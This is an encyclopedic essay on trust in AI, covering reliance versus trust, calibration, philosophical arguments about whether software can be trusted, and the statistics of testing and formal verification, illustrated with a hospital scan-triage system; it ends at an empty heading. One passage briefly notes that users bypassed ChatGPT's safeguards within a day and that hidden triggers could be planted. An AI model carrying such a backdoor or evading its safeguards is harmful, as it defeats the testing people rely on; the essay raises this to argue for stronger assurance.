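# Trust in AI: Technical Reliability, Standards, Auditing, Incentives and Human Oversight

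## What trust is and what it can be placed in

Trust in artificial intelligence is the willingness of people and organisations to depend on AI systems, and on those who build and oversee them, at some risk to themselves. Trust matters because most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect it. They see only its inputs and outputs, so they also rely on test results, certificates, the maker's reputation and the law. Some researchers hold that only evidence about the system's own behaviour should count when judging whether to trust it, while others hold that the people and institutions around the system have to earn trust as well.

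Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI system that sorts chest scans by urgency, so that radiologists, the doctors who read scans, see the most pressing ones first. The vendor claims that the system misses at most 1% of urgent cases, which means that out of 1,000 urgent patients, about ten at most should end up in the slow queue. The claim leaves out false alarms, so a system that marked every scan as urgent would satisfy it and be useless. No one at the hospital can confirm the figure by looking at the software. If the hospital buys the system, what is it trusting?

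### Who trusts, and in what

The hospital might be trusting the model, which is the trained program that scores each scan, or the product, which also includes the surrounding software, the instructions and the updates. Or it might be trusting the vendor that made the claim, an auditor who checked it, or the regulator that allowed the product onto the market.

What trust is placed in depends partly on who is trusting. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) groups the trusting parties in the research literature into users, subjects and controllers. In the hospital, the radiologists are users. The patients are subjects, because the system affects them but they do not operate it and can seldom refuse it. The hospital, as buyer, is a controller, as are developers and regulators, because they all shape the system or apply formal criteria to it. A radiologist trusts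 the product's ranking, while the purchasing committee trusts the vendor's figures and perhaps an auditor's report. The patient mostly trusts the hospital and may not know that the software exists.

Knowles and colleagues similarly divided the things people trust into the technology, the organisation behind it, and structures such as laws and sanctions. The studies they reviewed suggest that trust in an AI system depends at least partly on how trustworthy its maker or operator seems, and that people who lose trust in an algorithm can lose trust in the organisation too. Yet only 37% of the texts in their collection discussed the differences between these objects of trust, which helps explain why so much writing on "trust in AI" doesn't say what is being trusted.

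A statement about trust also needs to name the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that people usually trust someone to do something in particular and rarely trust them completely. The hospital might reasonably trust the system to rank adults' chest scans without having a view on whether it can rank children's.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed, even without being certain. People rely on chairs, the weather and each other's habits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which someone relies on a colleague to bring too much lunch to work and regularly eats the leftovers. If the colleague has in effect committed to bringing lunch for two, this starts to look like trust,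 and the colleague owes an apology for any day without it.

To trust is to rely on someone or something while accepting vulnerability and, on many accounts, expecting the trusted party to honour a commitment or obligation. Most research on the subject uses one of two definitions. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, *Human Factors*, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense or only rely on it. Both definitions require the trustor to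 have something to lose. If a hospital uses an AI system to rank scans but has a radiologist read every scan within minutes of its arrival, whatever the ranking, it needs very little trust in the system and gains very little from using it.

A trustworthy party has the qualities that make trust in it deserved, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is an attitude of the one who trusts, so a survey that finds high public trust in AI doesn't show whether AI deserves it. In the eighteen interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), people from different fields defined trustworthiness in much the same way but disagreed sharply about how to establish it. Some looked to engineering, others to statistics, experience in operation or containment.

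Trust, trustworthiness and reliance do not always match, and the mismatch has led to accidents and financial losses. Lee and See describe a case of trust without trustworthiness, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting its navigation system after it malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The opposite happened in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

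People can rely on something without trusting it, and this is easy to overlook. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a radiologist may doubt a system that ranks scans but still read them in the order it gives, because the hospital has reorganised its work around the ranking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring reliance separately, as behaviour, because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Usage logs showing that every radiologist follows the ranking would therefore be poor evidence that they trust the system, and no evidence that they should trust it.

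Warranted trust is trust that rests on good evidence that its object is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having good evidence from being right about the trusted party, which people often conflate when they call trust "warranted". Suppose the hospital runs a careful trial, finds five misses in 1,000 urgent cases, and buys the system, but an update later makes it worse without anyone noticing. The hospital's trust still has evidence behind it, but the evidence is out of date and the trust is now mistaken. If the hospital had instead bought the system because the sales team was charming, and the system happened to be excellent, its trust would be correct only by luck. A hospital that wants warranted trust needs good evidence and has to keep it up to date.

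### Calibrated trust

Lee and See treat the match between trust and capability as a matter of degree. Trust is calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system where they should not. Distrust falls short of those capabilities and leads to disuse, in which people forgo help the system could have given. On this view, more trust is not better in itself, and raising radiologists' trust in a mediocre system would do harm.

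Trust can match a system's overall capability and still be too high or too low in particular cases. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely it follows particular functions and moments. The vendor's 1% miss rate shows why specificity matters. Suppose 800 of the hospital's 1,000 urgent scans come from fixed machines and 200 from portable ones at the bedside, and the system misses four of the first group and six of the second. The vendor's claim is true overall, but the miss rate is 0.5% on the fixed machines and 3% on the portable ones. A radiologist who trusts the system equally on both is well calibrated on average but trusts it too much at the bedside, where the sickest patients may well be.

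The evidence Lee and See collect suggests that people's trust follows capability only loosely. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled the effect. Surprisingly, when automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards it caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what they see. A single result is thin support for that explanation, but it is reason enough not to equate a general readiness to trust with overtrust.

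Checking whether trust matches capability requires measuring both and comparing them, but researchers have no agreed way to do this, as Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*. Many studies ask people to rate their trust on a seven-point scale. Nobody can say what a five means, whether the step from five to six equals the step from four to five, or which score would be right for a system that misses 1% of urgent cases. Calibration is therefore more useful as a goal to correct towards than as a quantity that a hospital could report.

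### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues also reduced a long list of qualities that make a party seem trustworthy to three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having skills that give the party influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. In their example, a junior employee would hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee. Similarly, a vendor could have excellent engineers and keep its contracts to the letter, yet say nothing about a fault they do not cover.

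The model describes perceptions, so it explains why people trust. Whether they should trust depends on whether the party really has the perceived qualities, and machines and organisations differ in this respect.

Lee and See adapt the three qualities to automation as performance, process and purpose. Ability corresponds closely to performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds more loosely, but still usefully, to process, meaning whether the system's algorithms suit the situation and serve the operator's goals. A scan system that had learned to treat the emergency ward's scanner as a sign of urgency might perform well for months while following a rule that no radiologist would accept.

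Benevolence is harder to apply to automation because, as Lee and See acknowledge, loyalty and goodwill depend on intentions, which automation lacks. They answer that automation embodies the intentions of its designers, who build it for a purpose. Whether the scan system means well then depends on the people who decided what it should do and for whose benefit. Lee and See also describe an experiment in which trust in people differed from trust in machines. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. How trustworthy participants thought they themselves appeared affected whether they handed control to the supposed operator, but not whether they handed it to the machine. A radiologist's trust in the scan system lacks this mutual element,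 because the system forms no opinion of the radiologist.

An organisation fits the original model better, since a vendor has skills, can keep or break its principles, and can put patients ahead of a sale. The fit is still imperfect. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual's trust in another, and warned against mixing levels of analysis. Their definition of benevolence also sets aside the profit motive, which makes it hard to apply to a company that deals with the hospital in order to sell it something. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the three qualities, while their trust in the organisation depended on how much support and justice they saw in it. They also note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation the role requires, and a hospital's trust in an auditor or regulator is often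 of this kind. Researchers on AI still use both models, but *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, cautions that they may not capture features specific to AI, such as one-sided emotional attachments to a system.

### The technical and the sociotechnical account

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules it depends on to work. Benk and colleagues apply the idea to an AI system that looks for small fractures on radiographs in an orthopaedic clinic. They include in the system the software, the patients, surgeons, medical students and data engineers who deal with it, and the clinic's rules for how they do so. The chest-scan system also depends on people, since a correct "urgent" mark helps nobody if no radiologist is on duty to act on it. People who accept this description can still disagree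 about what trust should rest on.

On the technical account, trust in AI should rest on evidence about the system's own behaviour. The system's ranking affects the patient's care, and a missed collapsed lung does the same harm whatever the vendor's motives. Outsiders can also check the system's behaviour by giving it scans that doctors have already diagnosed, counting the misses, and repeating the test under other conditions. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) similarly defines trustworthiness as the properties of a system that justify relying on it. Defenders of this account can accept that companies, auditors and regulators matter because they improve the system or the evidence about it. They can add that a good reputation without measurements gives the hospital no reason to expect fewer than ten misses in a thousand.

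On the sociotechnical account, evidence about behaviour is necessary, but trust should also rest on the people and institutions around the system. The vendor's 1% depends on people's choices about which scans to include and what to call urgent. The product will change after the sale, staff will use it in ways the tests did not cover, and when it fails someone has to admit it and put it right. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, hold that whether an AI system is trustworthy depends as much on the people who design, develop, deploy and use it as on the system itself. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) goes further and presents trust in AI as trust in relationships with developers, deployers and lawmakers, mediated by the technology. On this view, a hospital that trusts the scan system is trusting, among other things, that the vendor will report faults and that a regulator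 would act if the vendor did not.

The two accounts have different implications when the behavioural evidence is equal. Suppose two systems each miss five urgent cases out of 1,000 in the hospital's own trial. On the technical account, the hospital has the same grounds for trusting either. On the sociotechnical account, it may still have good reason to prefer one, for instance because its vendor has a record of reporting faults before customers find them.

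## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust an AI system, however well it works. People can rely on one, as they rely on a lift, but they can only trust other people and perhaps organisations. If that is right, a hospital that buys the chest-scan system relies on the software and, at most, trusts the vendor. The argument runs as follows:

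1. Trust, unlike reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal.
2. Only a party that can bear goodwill, hold commitments or answer for its actions can betray anyone.
3. AI systems can do none of these things.
4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Nothing here depends on how well the system performs. Software that never missed an urgent scan would still only be reliable.

### Betrayal and disappointment

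The first premise goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, to trust someone is to rely on that person's goodwill, and she noticed that people often keep relying on others they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned some of the food in the only local shop, customers still have to eat, so they keep buying there and count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners away. They are relying on the poisoners' fear rather than their goodwill. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them.

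Baier also points out that trusting someone usually means giving them some discretion. A parent who trusts a babysitter with a child lets the babysitter judge what the child needs. But a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. So goodwill is not enough even on Baier's account, because the trusted person must also understand the limits of the task.

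Karen Jones argued in a 1996 paper that people who trust expect the other person to be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on them, not just generally kind. A surgeon who is pleasant to everyone but unmoved by a patient's dependence on her would not meet that expectation.

On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Their motives are not part of the account. In a review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans observes that she also uses the idea of commitment to explain distrust and betrayal, which other philosophers had neglected.

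Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks Hawley went too far. He imagines a friend who promises to come to the pub and forgets, but turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. She has kept her word by luck, so her arrival is no evidence that she is trustworthy. Bennett therefore adds a requirement that the trusted party be motivated by the commitment. This makes it harder to argue that machines can be trusted, because software might do what somebody promised without the promise being any part of the reason.

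### Why an AI system would fail the test

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies these accounts to AI and divides trust into five parts: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about its motive. The first three can apply to AI. A radiologist can be confident in the scan system, think it competent and be exposed to its mistakes. According to Ryan, the last two do not apply.

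He says that people are disappointed when a computer won't start, a lift is out of order or a dog left at home tears up the couch, but that it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. He discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur won't drive through a red light while Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani feels let down by the robot but admits that accusing it of betrayal would be unfair, since its program left it no other choice.

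Ryan argues that today's AI cannot be trusted for its motives, because it feels nothing and so cannot care that anyone is counting on it, even if engineers program it to imitate caring. Ryan also argues that it cannot properly be blamed, which rules out trust based on what the other party ought to do. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes the same distinction for clinical systems, which it describes as reliable at best, but not trustworthy.

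Ryan also has a practical worry that if people call the software trustworthy, its makers may find it easier to treat a missed collapsed lung as the software's failure. He would rather speak of "reliable AI" and keep the responsibility with those who build and use it. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't support the claim that trust in AI is impossible, since a hospital could say that it trusts the software and still sue the vendor.

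### Objections to the premises

One can resist the argument by denying that trust requires any possibility of betrayal. On predictive accounts, to trust is to expect good performance when something is at stake, whatever the other party's motives. Lee and See's definition of trust in automation is close to this. Ryan answers with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. A predictive account implies that the women can trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong.

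The example shows that people want something from an employer that a good forecast can't supply, but not that such a forecast never counts as trust. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, point out that people often talk of trusting a new, well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old one. Anyone who thinks these people are mistaken has to explain why the mistake is so common. Kelp and Simion add that if God is perfectly good and all-powerful, believers trust in God without any risk of betrayal. The first premise therefore describes only one kind of trust, though an important one.

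The same two philosophers challenge the second premise more ambitiously in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023). They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. A heart ought to beat in a certain way because its function is to pump blood, even though it has no mind. An artefact can get its function from what its designers intend it to do, or from something useful that earlier things of its kind did and that explains why people still make them. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to what the earlier things did.

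Simion and Kelp illustrate the point with a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The system works as designed, so if its commitments came from its design, it would be as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours, which seems absurd. On their view the system fails, because people keep making diagnostic systems to find tumours. Likewise, the chest-scan vendor could not make a poor product trustworthy by writing a modest specification and meeting it.

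They also use AI to argue against Hawley's view that people can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments they might not keep. A self-driving car that avoided every commitment would never carry a passenger, and nobody would call it trustworthy, though the same caution may be sensible for a busy colleague.

Kelp and Simion suggest that betrayal and disappointment involve the failure of different kinds of expectation. In Hawley's example of the surplus lunches, the person who eats the leftovers can predict that there will be more tomorrow but has no claim to them. Since there are facts about how an AI system should work, people's expectations of it can be more than predictions, and perhaps it can betray them after all.

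Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that Simion and Kelp's account works well for cancer diagnosis but doubts that it extends much further. His example is YouTube's recommender, which could be perfectly disposed to keep people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member can be trustworthy at carrying out the boss's orders. Their answer is consistent, but trustworthiness in this sense is of little use to the people an AI system affects. A patient, for example, wants to know more than whether a scan system performs its function well.

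The other reply, from the philosopher Dong-yong Choi, is that having a function doesn't amount to having an obligation. Kelp and Simion respond that a thing with a function ought to do its job only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has done nothing wrong. This limits when the obligation applies, but it doesn't show that the obligation belongs to the satnav. A car ought to start in the morning, and when it doesn't, the owner complains to the garage. The second premise was about being answerable to someone, and a car's function doesn't make the car answerable, though it does give people a standard for judging it.

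Alon Jacovi and colleagues made a more modest proposal in 2021, describing trust in AI as contractual. Duenser and Douglas summarise contractual trust as the belief that the trusted party will uphold a contract. For an AI system, the contract is a stated or implied property, and the user accepts some vulnerability in depending on it. In the hospital's case, the stated property is the vendor's 1% miss rate.

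This is very useful because it makes people say what they are trusting the system to do, and much of what they say can then be tested. But the agreement is with the vendor, not the software, so if the miss rate turns out to be 3%, the vendor has broken it. Contractual trust in a system looks very much like reliance on a clearly stated property, and a defender of the original argument can accept all of it and call it reliance. Implied properties are harder to handle, because the hospital may never have thought to ask that the system not treat the use of the emergency ward's scanner as a sign of urgency.

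### Systems that make promises

Ryan wrote in 2020 about AI built for narrow tasks, which did not tell its users what it would do. Suppose the vendor now adds a chat window, and the system tells a radiologist that it will always say when it is unsure of a ranking. A promise is the clearest case of a commitment, so does the system now have a commitment to do this?

On Baier's or Jones's account, the promise changes nothing because the words are no evidence of goodwill. Bennett's account makes the question harder. He argues that anything people trust must be able to take on commitments, understand and act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. He deliberately sets these requirements low enough for organisations to meet them without having feelings. A conversational system that keeps to an instruction through a long exchange, and changes course when a radiologist corrects it, shows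 something like the last two of these capacities.

It is doubtful that the system has the first capacity, taking on a commitment. Speakers who commit to something can be held to it by others, and producing the usual words is not enough to bring that about. The vendor may replace the model overnight, and the new one may have no record of the promise. Even if the old model stays, the radiologist can't demand compensation from it, and it has no standing to lose. If the system fails to flag a ranking despite good reason to doubt it, the radiologist's complaint goes to the vendor, who chose to sell a product that produces such promises.

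A stated promise can still be useful because it describes a behaviour that the hospital can check, by counting how often the system admits doubt on scans that it then gets wrong. The hospital could use that count to decide how far to rely on the promise. The wording alone would be weak evidence and could mislead, since a system can learn to sound committed more easily than it can learn when it is wrong. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* holds designers responsible if their choices encourage over-reliance or emotional attachment that ends in deception, because they have then violated norms of honesty and respect. Duenser and Douglas similarly warn that seeing intentions in an AI system can obscure what its developers are responsible for.

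Some future system might keep a stable identity, remember its promises and face some penalty for breaking them. The third premise would then need a new defence, because it is a claim about what AI systems are like and could become false. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, thinks that current AI can only be reliable, but similarly allows that later systems might have the kind of agency that goodwill requires.

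### A calculator, a guide dog, a bridge and a surgeon

The table compares the accounts on familiar cases, showing whether each account allows a person to trust the thing in question or only rely on it.

| What trust requires | Calculator | Guide dog | Bridge | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goodwill | No | Arguably | No | If she cares about the patient |
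| A commitment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Obligations from a function or role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stated or implied contract | Yes, to add correctly | Yes, to stop at kerbs | Yes, to bear a given load | Yes, to meet a standard of care |

Stricter accounts of trust treat the calculator and the bridge alike, although a wrong sum is usually a nuisance and a collapsing bridge can kill people. On these accounts, high stakes don't turn reliance into trust. A driver stakes her life on a bridge when she crosses it, and if it collapses, her family will want to know what the engineers and inspectors did.

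A guide dog is a harder case than Ryan's dog, a pet alone in the house that merely disappoints its owner. A guide dog is attached to its handler and learns to refuse a command that would lead into traffic, so it uses something like the discretion that Baier describes. It may well have goodwill, but it has promised nothing, and blaming it for a mistake would make little sense. The talking scan system is the reverse case, since it makes promises but has no goodwill. Goodwill and answerability can evidently exist separately, yet the second premise lists them together as if either would be enough.

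A surgeon can be trusted on every account, though for different reasons. Suppose she finds a patient obnoxious but operates superbly because it is her duty. Hawley can say that the patient is right to trust her. Baier and Jones would find that harder to say, because her care owes little to goodwill towards him. Most patients would be content with such a surgeon, which suggests that goodwill is too much to ask in dealings with professionals. Patients do need someone who has accepted a duty and can be called to account for it.

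### Whether organisations can hold commitments

Ryan urges the field to put more effort into making organisations trustworthy. The case for trusting the company instead of its software requires a further premise, that organisations can hold commitments and act on them. A company has no feelings either, so if lacking feelings disqualifies the scan system from being trusted, it may also disqualify the vendor.

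Hawley's account seems best suited to companies, but in *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017) she argued that the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability matters less for collectives than for individuals. One of her reasons, as Bennett sets it out, is that most apparent resentment towards a group is really aimed at its members or at wider social structures. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill is the hard case for this view, because many people were furious with BP itself, whose negligence killed 11 workers. Some philosophers reply that BP cannot feel the pain of those it harmed, so anger at it resembles anger at a broken machine.

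Bennett grants that this may be right about resentment but still defends trust in groups. A corrupt politician may rely on a weak court system to let him escape, but it would be strange to say he trusts the courts. So relying on an institution differs from trusting it, whatever one thinks about resentment. Bennett says the difference lies in commitments. A company that runs a factory takes on legal duties about pollution, and it can understand them, act on them and respond when someone points out a breach. Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis, likewise argues that organisations have the capacities to respond properly when people rely on them.

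Bennett thinks the commitments belong to the institution as well as the people inside it, because trust in an institution can survive a complete change of staff. That trust can also fail when bureaucracy obstructs excellent staff. If the scan vendor agrees to report every serious fault to its customers, it still has that duty after the engineer who drafted the clause leaves.

The same point counts against Song's proposal that people can trust the whole network around an AI system if its technology is reliable and its people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when all its technology works well and everyone in it means well. Well-meaning engineers and careful radiologists could still run a service that misses urgent cases more often at the bedside than elsewhere, because nobody was assigned to check for the difference. The hospital needs to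 know what the organisation has committed to do and whether anyone there is responsible for doing it.

The further premise is plausible, then, at least for organisations that can sign contracts and answer for breaking them. But it shows only that a vendor can be trusted, not that a particular vendor deserves to be. For that, the political theorist Russell Hardin offers a less demanding test than goodwill. He describes trust as encapsulated interest, meaning that we trust others when we have reason to think they will treat our interests as part of their own, usually because they want the relationship to continue. A vendor that hopes the hospital will renew its contract has this kind of reason to report faults promptly.

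Because the patient has no contract with the vendor to renew, the vendor's interest may encapsulate the hospital's wish for shorter queues and lower costs but not the interest of a patient whose scan waits in the slow queue. Hardin's test also fits regulators badly, since patients would not want a regulator that depended on keeping the vendor happy. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) suggests that a better test for public officials is to ask what commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them.

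The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should try to place trust intelligently, giving it only to those who deserve it. This requires evidence of honesty and competence in the matter at hand, for which a general reputation is a poor substitute. In a passage that Ryan quotes, she also notes that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree about reliability but need not agree about where to place their trust. For example, two hospitals that read the same trial results should estimate much the same miss rate for the scan system. One might still reject the vendor because it kept quiet about a fault in an earlier product, while the other might accept the vendor's explanation and buy the system.

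## What testing and formal verification can establish

A hospital can decide how far to rely on software without settling whether anyone can trust software in the full sense. On the technical account, the decision depends on evidence about the system's behaviour, which usually comes from testing. For some software, engineers can also prove that a certain failure cannot occur, even on inputs nobody has tried.

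### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital runs the system on urgent scans that its radiologists have already diagnosed and finds no misses. If the system's true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p)^n. A system that misses exactly 1% of urgent cases would get 100 out of 100 right about 37% of the time, so finding no misses in 100 cases is weak evidence for the vendor's claim.

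The hospital needs a run so long that a system with a miss rate above 1% would seldom complete it. By convention, "seldom" means at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Setting p = 0.01 and taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the hospital needs at least 299 urgent cases. To support a miss rate of at most 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing three by the miss rate gives approximately the number needed. The last column of the table assumes that one scan in 20 is urgent.

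| Miss rate the hospital wants to rule out | Urgent cases needed, with no misses | Scans to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| Above 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The phrase is easily misread as meaning that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. The hospital also needs to know how many trials the vendor ran, because a vendor that ran 14 trials of a system with a 1% miss rate and published only the best would have about an even chance of being able to publish one with no misses.

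A single miss raises the number of cases needed from 299 to 473. The trial imagined earlier, with five misses in 1,000 urgent cases, falls just short of the usual standard, even though the observed miss rate is half the one the vendor promised. A system that truly missed 1% of urgent cases would still miss five or fewer in 1,000 about 6.6% of the time. The trial would have met the standard with four misses.

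Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the observer already believes and gives a probability for what will happen next. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again before it fails. So after 299 urgent cases without a miss, the hospital should give roughly even odds that the next 299 will also pass without one. Those odds are consistent with a miss rate well below 1%.

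### Failures too rare to find by testing

The numbers are manageable for a claim of 1%, but designers of civil aircraft commonly work to a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

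In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. They used the formula above, with n as the number of inputs per hour times the number of hours. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait for its first failure is about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once shortens the wait to 114 years.

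The method still fails if engineers fix faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's failure record and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers tend to fix the faults that cause frequent errors early, which leaves those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

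One exception is a system that receives inputs slowly but can process them quickly, because a short test can cover years of its work. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a program that gets one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to handle it could be tested against the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. The hospital's scan system also qualifies, since it could work through an archive of stored scans overnight. Establishing the right answers would take longer, because a radiologist has to diagnose every case. Testing can therefore support the vendor's 1% and, given more time, 0.1%, but nobody could use it to show that an AI system running a power grid will cause no blackout in a century.

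A hospital could miss fewer urgent cases by buying systems from two vendors and treating a scan as urgent if either marks it. If each system misses 1% of urgent cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only one urgent case in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A faint collapsed lung, for example, is hard for any system to see. Experiments found some gain from combining programs, but much less than independence would give.

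The other shortcut is to rely on the vendor's record. If all n of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, and we start with no opinion about how reliable the developer is, the chance that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%. The remaining one-in-twelve chance is too high for a system on which many lives depend, so a good record can't establish what testing leaves unproven.

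### Proof in place of sampling

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a specification, which is an exact written statement of what the system must do. For the hospital's software, the specification might be that every scan marked urgent enters the queue ahead of every other scan, and that no scan ever drops out of the queue. Engineers then describe the system and its surroundings mathematically, including the program's code and assumptions such as that the server's memory works. A person or a program proves that the specification follows from this description, and a small checking program confirms each step. A successful proof covers every possible sequence of scans, including ones that no tester would think of.

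Such a proof would not show whether the right scans are marked urgent. To prove a miss rate of at most 1%, someone would first have to define an urgent scan mathematically, in terms of its pixels. Anyone with that definition could use it to sort the scans and would hardly need a trained model. Researchers who verify neural networks, which learn from examples, therefore tend to prove narrower properties, for instance that slightly changing a particular scan's brightness will never change its label from "urgent" to "not urgent". A network with that property could still be wrong about the scan.

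*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal verification to powerful AI systems acting in the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every effect that bears on safety and, where possible, overstate the danger. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about risk. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, in a form others can check.

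The guarantee can be a proof that something never happens, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate that becomes exact as computing power grows. For example, a hospital might want to know that the chance of an urgent patient waiting over an hour is below one in 10,000, given a stated model of patient arrivals, scanners and staffing.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such guarantees, because testers may miss the dangerous input. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers can also search for failures, and someone could even plant a hidden trigger that no tester could feasibly find. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory.

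Comparing AI to bridge engineering supports a need for theory, but not necessarily for proof. Andrew Dickson observes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers' calculations about bridges are estimates, and that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk.

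Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because the developer must still convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers worked directly on the threats that worry them.

Both critics are right that a guarantee can be no better than its world model. But Dickson is wrong to treat the proposal as a promise of zero failures, because its definition allows for limits on the probability of failure. One reader who commented on his essay objected that he had picked an impossibly broad target. Predicting whether any DNA sequence could harm a human body is far beyond current science, but proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse a fixed list of pathogens is a much narrower task. The critics also undervalue writing down a world model, which lets outsiders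 read it and find mistakes. Tests rely on assumptions about the world too, but testers often leave them unstated.

Another criticism comes from mathematics. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. Under those definitions no system can be all three, because there will be problems that a person can provably solve and the system can't. The proof resembles Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The result rules out a machine that is certified never to be wrong and is also as capable as people in every task, but it doesn't apply to the scan system, which may make some mistakes and need not match people at everything.

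### What engineers have proved so far

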